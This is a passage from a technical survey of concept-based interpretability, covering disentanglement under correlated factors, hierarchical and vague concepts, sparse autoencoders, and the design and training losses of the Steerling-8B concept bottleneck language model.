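*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) tested both remedies on labelled data with a less visible kind of correlation. The label "walking" can mean a stroll or a brisk walk, and some people rarely walk briskly. Conditional independence requires that, among all examples of walking, the activity variable contains no information about who is walking. The variable may then have to discard pace, because pace helps to identify the person, even though it also helps to distinguish a brisk walk from a run.

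Both remedies were less accurate than plain training on labels for most of the seven datasets: conditional independence for four and factorised support for six. Conditional independence lost the most accuracy on pictures of coloured digits, where the network had to classify digits as odd or even and the usual match between digits and colours was reversed for the test. Plain training reached 79.2% accuracy there, compared with 58.5% for conditional independence and 66.5% for factorised support.

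Hu and Chen's method searches for subgroups within each label and makes the variables independent within each subgroup. It reached 85.2% on the digits, and across all seven datasets it beat the best competing method by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Three of the datasets had artificial subgroups, which suited their method. On the four with natural correlations, conditional independence was never more than 0.6 points worse than plain training, and was once 6.1 points better. So whether conditional independence fails seems to depend on how much hidden variation there is within each label.

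### A definition that allows for correlation

Correlation also raises the question of what disentanglement should mean. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, define it with two conditions on a variable $Z$ that should represent a factor $Y$ of an input $X$:

- $Z$ is **sufficient** if it contains everything the input reveals about the factor, so that $I(Y;X\mid Z)=0$.
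- $Z$ is **minimal** if, once the factor is known, it reveals nothing more about the input, so that $I(Z;X\mid Y)=0$.

A minimal height variable can still predict foot length, but among people of the same height it carries no information about their feet, the lighting or the background. Conditional independence is a weaker requirement, because two concept variables can be conditionally independent even if one of them also encodes the lighting or the background.

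Real variables rarely meet either condition exactly, so Almudévar and Ortega turn the conditions into scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{minimality}=\frac{I(Z;Y)}{I(Z;X)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{I(Z;Y)}{I(Y;X)}.$$

The leaky size variable from the ball example also differs slightly with colour. If all four combinations of size and colour are equally common, it carries two bits, one of them about size, so its sufficiency is 1 and its minimality is 0.5. If instead 90% of the large balls are red and 90% of the small ones are blue, the variable works as before, but its minimality rises to 0.68 because most of its information about colour now follows from size. If every large ball were red and every small one blue, its minimality would be 1.

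Almudévar and Ortega consider this rise correct. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a score should depend only on the encoder, not on how the factors are correlated. Each position makes sense for different uses. While the correlation holds, the size variable's extra information about colour is harmless. But if someone repaints a large red ball blue, the size variable changes even though the ball's size hasn't. The minimality score on the original data can be perfect even when the variable has this problem.

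The scores did well in Almudévar and Ortega's own tests. With four artificial factors, they were the only scores that stayed at 1 for perfectly separated variables at every level of dependence. The researchers then trained 36 encoders on each of three picture datasets. Sufficiency tracked how well a classifier could predict the factors from a single variable, as expected from its definition. Minimality tracked whether a variable changed only when its own factor changed, and this relation held across levels of dependence. The minimality result is better evidence for the scores. Independent tests seem to be lacking. The scores also require labels, and they sort values into bins, which becomes impractical when concepts or representations have many dimensions.

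### Setting a combination that never occurred

Corrections and other interventions can produce combinations of concepts that were absent from a network's training data. Suppose a bird model misses both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, which usually occur together. If a person corrects only the breast, the output part receives a yellow breast and a white belly, which may not match any species. Koh and colleagues avoided some of these cases by correcting groups of related concepts together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead learn how concepts depend on each other. In the energy-based design, correcting one concept also updates correlated concepts.

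This helps when someone is correcting a mistake about a real bird, but it is a hindrance when a user wants to know what the model would predict for a tall person with small feet, because raising the height also raises the foot length. The user can set both values, but then the output part has to handle a combination that may be missing from its training data.

Correlated training data may not determine what the output part should do. Suppose that the right answer is a person's height $h$, but in every training example $h$ equals foot length $f$, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The rules $h$, $f$ and $2h-f$ then all give perfect answers in training. For a person with $h=2$ and $f=0$, they give 2, 0 and 4. Even if the network's variables are perfectly separated and correctly named, we can't tell from them which rule it has learned until we try a combination that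 breaks the correlation.

The value a person inserts can also cause trouble. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) asks how anyone can intervene on a variable without knowing which values it takes when its concept has a given value. Koh and colleagues take a high or low value from the training data. If birds with yellow breasts nearly always had yellow bellies in that data, and the breast variable leaks information about the belly, the inserted value may also indicate a yellow belly.

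Networks can sometimes handle new combinations. Träuble and colleagues tested their best Shapes3D model on pictures of large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with large objects in training. The model reconstructed the pictures well, and its codes for them regularly extended the pattern of the old codes. But it started from a picture of the new combination, and changing either of its two mixed variables still changed both size and angle. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiment with missing pairs of digits, the network did not reliably combine new pairs even with full labels for the digits.

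## What happens when human concepts are nested, vague or incomplete?

Height and foot length are correlated, but everyone has both, so they fit into a flat list of variables more easily than many human concepts do. For example, every dog is an animal, and only things with beaks have a beak shape. "Red" has no sharp boundary. A list of concepts can also omit one that matters for the task. Better labels solve some of these problems, but others require a representation that doesn't assign one variable to each concept.

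### Variables that exist only sometimes

In a flat list of concepts, "hooked beak" must have a value even for a fish. A value of 0 could mean that the beak is straight or that there is no beak. More labels of the same kind wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, arrange variables in a tree, which they compare to a form on a screen where choosing one option reveals further sliders. Their Spaceshapes pictures show a moon, a star or a ship at varying positions. Moons also vary in phase, stars in sharpness and ships in angle. Some ships have a jet of varying length. A moon therefore needs three continuous variables, two for position and one for phase, while a ship with a jet needs four.

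Their method learns the tree without labels:

1. An autoencoder compresses the data.
2. Around each example, the method finds the directions in which similar examples vary. It merges neighbouring examples with similar directions into groups.
3. It links groups with few directions to groups with more directions that enclose them, and builds the tree from these links.
4. A second autoencoder learns variables for this tree and switches off those that don't apply. It penalises dependence much as FactorVAE does, but only among examples where a variable is active.

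The researchers tested this on Spaceshapes and on eight datasets of line segments cut repeatedly into pieces. The method found the right tree for eight of the nine datasets and came close on the last. Its variables were almost perfectly disentangled on six datasets and better disentangled than those of flat methods on all nine. A stronger independence penalty often made the flat methods worse. But all nine datasets are synthetic, and each example follows a single path down the tree, whereas real things can follow several, as a dog is both an animal and a pet.

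Even a correct tree doesn't fully determine the variables. No picture has both a moon and a star, so one variable can hold either the moon's phase or the star's sharpness, depending on the shape. One of the flat models learned such a variable. By design, Ross and Doshi-Velez's main score doesn't penalize this, but a person would need two names for the variable, one for each shape. Labels could determine whether the model uses one shared variable or two separate ones, as long as the labelling scheme includes "doesn't apply".

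### Making "dog" imply "animal"

A network with separate variables for "dog" and "animal" can label an input as a dog but not as an animal. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) try to prevent this by representing concepts in hyperbolic space. Nested concepts can be arranged as a tree, and the number of branches in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. Ordinary space soon has too little room for them, but hyperbolic space has enough because it also grows exponentially with distance from the centre.

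The method uses an existing model of images and text that places concepts in hyperbolic space. Each concept has a cone, which is wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. A picture activates concept $i$ by

$$a_i=\max\left(0,\ \eta-\frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the picture's angle from the cone's axis, $\omega_i$ is half the cone's width and $\eta$ is a tolerance. Suppose $\eta$ is 1.2 and the "dog" cone has a half-width of 20 degrees. A picture at 16 degrees gets an activation of 0.4, and one at 26 degrees gets 0.

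With a limit of ten active concepts, this model reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.3% for a flat label-free bottleneck whose image model had the same training data. Without the limit, accuracy was 58.1% and 55.3% respectively, so the geometry mainly helps when explanations have to be short.

The cones make hierarchical consistency more likely but don't guarantee it, although the paper describes the activations as consistent "by construction". When the paper tested this on a dataset of scenes with $\eta$ at 1.5, the parent concept was active in 84% of the cases where its child was active, compared with 63% for the flat model. With $\eta$ at 1.2, the figures were 17% and 8%.

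When a user corrects the model by switching off a concept such as "animal", the model also switches off every concept below it in its hierarchy. In simulated corrections, this fixed 19% more wrong answers than the flat model did.

A simple rule could guarantee consistency by never letting the value for "animal" fall below the value for "dog", but it would require knowing which concepts are parents of which. WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, contained only 101 of the 613 concepts that Uyterlinde and colleagues used for one dataset. They also note that bird identification depends more on details such as a spotted wing than on parent–child relations.

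### Do sparse autoencoders find hierarchies by themselves?

Training a sparse autoencoder to use few active features can merge general concepts into specific ones. A picture of a dog could activate both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature. But if the "dog" direction already includes what all animals have in common, the "dog" feature is enough, and the "animal" feature stays inactive for dogs. Researchers call this absorption.

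In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of sparse autoencoder on the internal states of three image models. For most types, they built a hierarchy after training by linking a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. They used 500,000 pictures to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to test them.

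With the image model CLIP, about a third of the features in an ordinary TopK autoencoder fitted into a hierarchy, and child features were mostly more specific than their parents. But most hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was an autoencoder trained under several nested limits on the number of active features, in which about a third of the 3,341 linked features were at depth three or more.

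Absorption also occurred in a milder form, in which parent and child were both active but the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. In another design, which had a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each, parents and children were active together as intended, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents.

Some of the learned groups only partly made sense. One feature for birds had chickens below it, divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but angels were also grouped under birds. Another group combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions and these things share the word "pool". Labels could correct such groups, but they wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful.

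A single concept can also be spread over several features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features with human labels for birds and everyday scenes. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than the best single feature. The researchers suggest that "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. However, their test counts a group as active when any of its features is active, so this group would also be active for a plain belly.

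Linear probes trained on the labels did much better than any of the feature groups. The internal states therefore contained more information about these concepts than the features recovered, and it could be read with a single labelled direction per concept. This suggests that "striped belly" can have its own variable if someone labels it. Linking that variable to "belly" also requires either a known hierarchy or a method that learns one.

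### Similarity judgements in place of names

A list of names also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. The labels "dog", "fish" and "fern" don't show that people consider a dog and a fish more alike than a dog and a fern. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) trained image models on similarity judgements like this one.

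They started with a dataset in which 12,340 people had seen sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. It contains 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. A model's probability of pairing pictures $a$ and $b$, and so rejecting the third picture $c$, is

$$\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}},$$

where $S$ is the similarity between the model's internal states for two pictures. If dog and fish have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, the model rejects the fern with a probability of 0.58.

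The researchers first transformed the states of one image model linearly, so that its probabilities matched estimates of how divided people would be. This teacher model then answered 10 million new questions about ImageNet pictures, and other models learned to reproduce its answers. A new set of human judgements tested three kinds of distinction:

| Odd one out depends on | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
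|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Details within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model's score can exceed the level of agreement among people because the test compares its answers with the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. The training helped most with broad categories. Before this training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Accuracy when learning from one labelled example per class also improved in 32 of 40 tests.

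This is good evidence that a network can learn a hierarchy without anyone listing its levels. But no variable is labelled "animal", so nobody can look up that concept in the network or correct it. The method also gives each pair of pictures a single fixed similarity, although a dog resembles a wolf in its anatomy and a cat in its role as a pet. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the models do not account for context and that judgements may vary between people and cultures.

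### When 60 of 100 people call an object red

People also disagree about single labels, sometimes because a case is borderline and knowing everything about the object doesn't settle whether the concept applies. In 1978, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people questions such as whether a pumpkin is a fruit. People disagreed about borderline cases like this one, and many gave a different answer a month later. One way to describe such cases is graded membership, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. A ripe tomato might be red to degree 1 and a reddish-orange ball to degree 0.6.

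Suppose 100 people look at a ball and 60 call it red. A majority vote labels it "red", the same label it gives a tomato that all 100 call red. For a label $t$ and a prediction $p$, the loss that Locatello and colleagues used for labelled pictures is $-t\ln p-(1-t)\ln(1-p)$. With $t=1$, the loss is 0.51 for a prediction of 0.6 and only 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99, so training pushes the network towards certainty. With $t=0.6$, the share of people who called the ball red, the same two predictions give losses of 0.67 and 1.85, and the loss is lowest at $p=0.6$.

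Majority votes from small groups of annotators are noisy. If 60% of people would call a ball red, the majority of five randomly chosen people will call it red only 68% of the time, so two identical balls can easily get opposite labels. Keeping the individual answers is better. Even with one answer per ball, about 60% of the answers for many similar balls would be "red", and a network could learn 0.6 from them. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each bird species, which removes information about disagreement along with the mistakes.

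A label of 0.6 still doesn't record why people disagreed:

- The photograph may be too dark to show the colour. A better photograph would settle the question.
- The colour may lie between red and orange, so that the same person might answer differently tomorrow. Then 0.6 is a reasonable summary.
- Sixty people may always count this shade as red, while forty always count it as orange. Then 0.6 describes nobody's concept, and the network would need a separate "red" variable for each group.

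A better option for colour could be to give the network a variable for the measured hue, then fit a curve for each group that maps hue to the probability that the group would call it "red". A concept such as sarcasm has no agreed scale like this.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested how concept models handle uncertain corrections. Simulated users corrected a concept with a probability instead of a definite yes or no. The tasks included adding up handwritten digits in a picture and detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays. Models trained on definite labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was low.

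Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an uncertain correction contains less information. But training on uncertain labels recovered part of the benefit, sometimes even when users' level of uncertainty differed from that of the training labels. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

Real annotators' doubts are harder to use. In the bird dataset, annotators marked whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right, and researchers have to decide what number "probably" stands for. Collins and colleagues found that this choice affects accuracy. Also, when an annotator was unsure of a bird's wing colour, the mark doesn't show which other colours they were considering. Collins's team therefore collected new labels in which people give a probability to every possible value.

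Probability labels are clearly better when the annotator can't see a fact, such as whether an animal has a tail when a branch is in the way. They are less suited to vague concepts. Someone who sees a ball's exact shade may still be unable to decide whether it is red, and a single probability doesn't show whether the annotator was unsure for this reason or because of a bad view.

### When a missing concept distorts the others

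A missing concept can reduce accuracy, as it did when bird models had only 22 of the 112 concepts. It can also make the named concepts relate in unexpected ways. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise when the other falls. But diving into the ocean reduces both, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

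To detect such cases, the researchers compare directions in a network's internal states. The directions $q_1$ and $q_2$ belong to named concepts and come from a concept bottleneck model. The direction $d$ is an unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder. The similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$S(u,v)=\frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

The matrix $F$ comes from an ordinary classifier trained on the same task, and gives more weight to directions that change the classifier's answer. The three directions $q_1$, $q_2$ and $d$ are frustrated if $S(q_1,q_2)$ and the product $S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)$ have opposite signs.

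Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, and −0.6 and −0.7 with depth. The product of the two similarities with depth is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to −0.5, so the three are frustrated. The score for a pair of named concepts is the largest absolute value of this product among the unnamed features that frustrate the pair, or 0 if none do.

Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with each other, so frustration isn't a logical contradiction. The score also depends on the classifier. A linear classifier responds to the same direction everywhere, so every similarity is +1 or −1 and the signs always agree. The score would then be 0 even if an important concept were missing.

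In simulations of the traveller's task, average frustration was 0.20 on a round Earth and 0.13 on a flat one. Ordinary similarity, without $F$, didn't distinguish the two. Parisini and colleagues also generated 600 artificial datasets in which some concepts had no labels. Bottleneck accuracy was 69.9% when the unlabelled concepts conflicted with the relations among the labelled ones, 71.8% when they reinforced those relations, and 78.3% when they were independent. Accuracy was therefore only about two percentage points lower with conflict than with reinforcement.

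Two tests used real data. The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. Headlines with more positive sentiment tend to have less negative sentiment, but intensity rises with both. The second task was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 photographs, with wing pattern as the missing concept.

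| Task | Frustration without the third concept | Frustration with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The fall in frustration was barely statistically significant in both tests (p = 0.049), and the gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.06 and 0.10). The researchers also chose third concepts that they knew would cause frustration and didn't compare them with other useful concepts.

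In these two tests, labels for one more concept were enough, and each concept could keep a single variable. Someone who doesn't know which concept is missing would have only an unnamed feature to start from, and that feature might not match any human concept.

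## How was a large language model trained on 33,000 named concepts?

A general language model deals with far more subjects than a bird classifier, so a short list of named concepts would leave out most of what it needs. But people can't label enough text by hand for a long list. Recent attempts to build larger concept models have therefore used other models to choose the concepts and write most of the labels.

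### Models with hundreds of concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, inserted a layer of named concepts into existing language models and trained them to classify texts. Their main model, RoBERTa-base, has about 125 million parameters, and they gave it between 208 and 476 concepts depending on the task. ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each class. To label the texts, the researchers used a small model that turns text into vectors, and took the similarity between a text's vector and a concept's vector as the label. This took about 1.6 hours, whereas asking a language model whether each concept applied to each text would have taken 267 million queries for the largest task.

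Some of these labels were wrong, so the researchers corrected them using the known class of each text. If ChatGPT had proposed a concept for one class, texts in all other classes got a score of zero for it. With this correction, the models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But the correction also makes the concept labels depend on the right answer. Suppose ChatGPT proposed "friendly staff" for positive reviews. A negative review that praises the staff would get a zero, and a variable could match the labels fairly well just by tracking whether a review is positive. The species-wide bird labels have a similar flaw.

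Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a language model can learn to fill in missing ones much as it fills in missing words. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail et al., 2024) describes such models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. One layer has a neuron for each concept, and the model's predictions depend linearly on it. Setting these neurons changed the desired properties of generated proteins three times as much as competing methods did.

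Steerling-8B is larger than either of these and has far more named concepts. The company Guide Labs released the model's weights and code in February 2026 with a short announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and published a technical report in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs, which has an interest in the model's success, also built the concept list and ran the tests described below.

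### From documents to concepts

Guide Labs calls its labelling system Atlas. It has three stages:

1. Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags per chunk. For a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, these included "gaming", "how-to", "neutral" and "random-generation". The result was about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.
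2. A second model turned each distinct tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same group, for example. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 groups. (One example of a bad group contains "karol", "kalendar" and "karrablast", which have little in common except their spelling.) Mistral then named the remaining groups, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts were left.
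3. A smaller model, the annotator, learned to predict these concepts from a chunk of text. It then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

Guide Labs added about 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone and references to demographic groups, which brought the total to 33,732.

Most of the concepts are topics, such as "infant feeding nutrition" or "fire behavior and resistance". About 38% belong to science and mathematics, because the sampled documents contain a lot of both. A concept that matters to users but rarely appears in those documents may be missing from the list. Guide Labs sorted the concepts into a library classification, but the language model has a separate variable for each concept, and its design does not make a narrow concept such as "dropout regularization" imply a broad one such as "machine learning".

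Mistral rated how well the labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The annotator's predictions, which are the kind of labels that Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 or more as a success, but the instructions to Mistral define 2 as a "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". Mistral had also written the tags and the concept names, so it wasn't an independent judge. People rated small samples of the tags and the first concept labels about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which suggests that Mistral wasn't too generous with those labels. Guide Labs doesn't report human ratings for the annotator's predictions.

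### Why a missing label is not a negative

Mistral gives each chunk only 10 to 15 tags, which can't cover everything a passage contains. The Pokémon passage gives a formula for the number of attempts, 1 + 2 × the length of the current streak, but none of its tags is about arithmetic. If training counted every missing label as a "no", the annotator would learn that passages like this one contain no arithmetic. Training on the positive labels alone wouldn't work either, because the annotator could get a perfect score by predicting every concept for every chunk.

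Guide Labs therefore added a loss for data with positive and unlabelled examples. In its standard form, this loss first treats all unlabelled chunks as negatives, then subtracts an estimate of the penalty from positives hidden among them. Suppose 5% of all chunks contain arithmetic. The penalty for calling a typical arithmetic chunk negative is 3, and the average penalty over unlabelled chunks is 0.25. The hidden positives account for about 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 of this, so the loss counts only the remaining 0.10.

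Missing labels also make the annotator hard to evaluate. If it correctly finds arithmetic in the Pokémon passage, a comparison with the labels counts this as a mistake. Guide Labs therefore relied on ratings to judge its quality.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can invent a plausible name for almost any group of words. To find out whether the Atlas names describe ideas that people recognise, Guide Labs ran a two-part study with human annotators. For each concept $c$ it made a list of words $w$ that are unusually common in chunks with that label, ranked by

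$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that makes up 1% of the text in those chunks and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100.

In the first part, nine people looked at the word lists for 100 concepts without seeing the Atlas names. They suggested names of their own and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the list coherent in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

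In the second part, eight people rated how well several names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. They gave 1,025 ratings in total, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas name, written by Mistral | 3.98 |
| Name written by another person in the first part | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
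| Name of a nearby concept in the library classification | 2.08 |

The low ratings for the wrong names show that the raters paid attention to the words. The Atlas names also had a larger advantage over the human ones when the word list was fairly coherent, which suggests that Mistral was describing real patterns. So the study is good evidence that a language model can name such groups at least as well as people who have only a list of words. Mistral had more information than they did, because it named each group from a sample of 50 to 100 of its tags.

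The study is much weaker evidence about the library as a whole. The 34 concepts in its second part are about 0.1% of the library. Even if the 100 concepts had been a simple random sample, finding 17% of them incoherent would be compatible with a true share of 11% to 26%, or roughly 3,700 to 8,600 concepts. Guide Labs instead took ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches of the classification and ten from the rest, so science made up a tenth of the sample but more than a third of the library.

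Nobody in this study read the chunks, so the study could miss cases where a name fits a concept's typical words but the annotator often attaches it to the wrong passages. Guide Labs acknowledges that the study doesn't validate every concept and recommends further checks for specific uses.

### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual

Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens. It works in blocks of 64 tokens. It can use visible tokens on both sides of a masked token within a block, but it can't use later blocks. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often spans several words, and the model can fill in several words at once. The company has also added the same concept module to ordinary next-token models.

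For each token, the main part of the network computes an internal state $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first uses two small networks, $f$ and $g$, to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones:

$$k=\sigma(f(h)),\qquad u=\sigma(g(h)).$$

Each named concept $i$ also has a learned vector $K_i$, and each unnamed concept $j$ has a vector $U_j$. The model multiplies these vectors by the activations and adds them up:

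$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever these two sums leave out, and the output layer receives all three parts:

$$\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u,\qquad \bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

The output layer has a row of weights $W_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit, which determines its probability relative to the other tokens, is therefore also a sum of three parts:

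$$\ell_y=\hat k^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Suppose the concept "English football" has an activation of 0.7, and the dot product of its vector with the row for "goalkeeper" is 3. The concept then adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to the logit of "goalkeeper". If the other named concepts add 0.4, the unnamed ones 1.0 and the residual 0.5, the logit is 4.0. Setting "English football" to zero while keeping everything else fixed lowers the logit to 1.9. This effect follows directly from the equation, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

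In normal use, $\bar h$ always equals $h$ because the residual makes up any difference. This would be true even if the concept vectors were random and meant nothing. There are also about 135,000 concept vectors in a space of only 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and many combinations of them add up to the same state. The model's training therefore determines whether it uses a combination that people would find sensible.

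The model includes unnamed concepts because no list of names covers everything in a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the August version of the technical report, describes an earlier generative model, from 2024, with a similar unnamed channel. Guide Labs chose three unnamed concepts for every named one after finding that five gave no clear benefit in a smaller model. To save memory, it stores the unnamed concepts' vectors as a product of two smaller matrices, which takes about 27 million numbers instead of 414 million.

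An earlier design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model that passes only $\hat k+\hat u$ to the output layer, which makes it a true bottleneck. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, the model's accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. The company kept the residual but trained the model to rely on it less.

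### Four losses

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{LM}}+\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{concept}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{rec}}+\lambda_3L_{\mathrm{indep}},$$

and Guide Labs set all three weights to 1 for the main run. $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens behind the masks.

The concept loss compares the named concepts with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark the tokens that express the concept, so the model first combines its activations $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ over all tokens $t$ in the chunk:

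$$k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t}).$$

If the activations were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept appears at least once. For a chunk of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. The concept loss then adds up the following over all named concepts, where $y_c$ is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if it doesn't:

$$-y_c\log k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}}-(1-y_c)\log(1-k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}}).$$

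A value of 0.78 costs 0.24 if the label is present and 1.53 if it isn't.

This rule lets the model determine which tokens express a concept, and one strong activation is enough. However, 150 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each also give 0.78, so the model could in principle satisfy a label by spreading a faint activation over the whole chunk, without locating the concept in any particular token.

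The formula also treats a missing label as a negative, although Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo describe unlabelled concepts as "unknown". This does less harm than it would with the original tags, because the annotator scores every concept for every chunk. But the annotator misses some concepts and keeps only a limited number per chunk. When it leaves out a concept that is present, the loss pushes the language model to leave it out too.

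The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out. If $\hat k^{\mathrm{true}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts, the target for the unnamed part is $h-\hat k^{\mathrm{true}}$. The loss is the squared distance from that target, averaged over the masked positions:

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}}=\mathrm{mean}\,\big\|\hat u-(h-\hat k^{\mathrm{true}})\big\|^2.$$

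The better the model fits both the labels and this target, the less remains for the residual.

The independence loss discourages the unnamed part from repeating what the named part already contains. For a batch of $B$ tokens, let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the values of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ after subtracting their averages, and let $d$ be 4,096. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\big\|\Psi^\top\Phi\big\|_F^2,$$

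which adds up the squares of all the covariances between the two parts. It is zero when they are uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent, like colour + size and colour − size in the ball example.

Funke and colleagues showed that requiring two correlated concepts to have independent variables makes at least one of those variables worse. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem. The loss doesn't compare named concepts with each other, so "height" and "foot length" could remain correlated if both were on the list. It also adjusts only the unnamed part. But the unnamed concepts may lose useful information that is correlated with a named one.

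### Feeding in the true labels

The language-modelling loss can encourage leakage, just as the output loss does in joint training. To limit this, Guide Labs uses a technique called teacher forcing. With probability $\alpha$, it replaces the predicted part $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\mathrm{true}}$, so the output layer receives true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. When this happens, the prediction of the masked words no longer depends on the predicted concept activations, so the language-modelling loss cannot distort them. Teacher forcing also protects the output layer from poor concept predictions early in training.

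The probability $\alpha$ is 1 for the first 15% of the main run, falls to 0.5 by the halfway point, and then stays there. Guide Labs lowered it from 1 because the model has no labels once people use it, so it needs practice with its own predictions. In tests on the smaller model, letting $\alpha$ fall to 0 during the main run made the words that each concept promotes match its name less closely. Mistral rated this match at about 3.7 out of 5 on average when $\alpha$ stayed at 0.5, and about 2.6 when it fell to 0.

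A similar schedule replaces the unnamed part with its target, $h-\hat k^{\mathrm{true}}$. At the start of training, both replacements happen every time, so the two parts add up to exactly $h$. The output layer therefore begins by learning from the same kind of state as in an ordinary language model, and everything the labels don't cover can reach it through the unnamed part. Teacher forcing doesn't limit what the unnamed part can contain, and it keeps other information out of the named variables only temporarily, because $\alpha$ falls to 0 in the final stage of training.

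### The main run and the repairs

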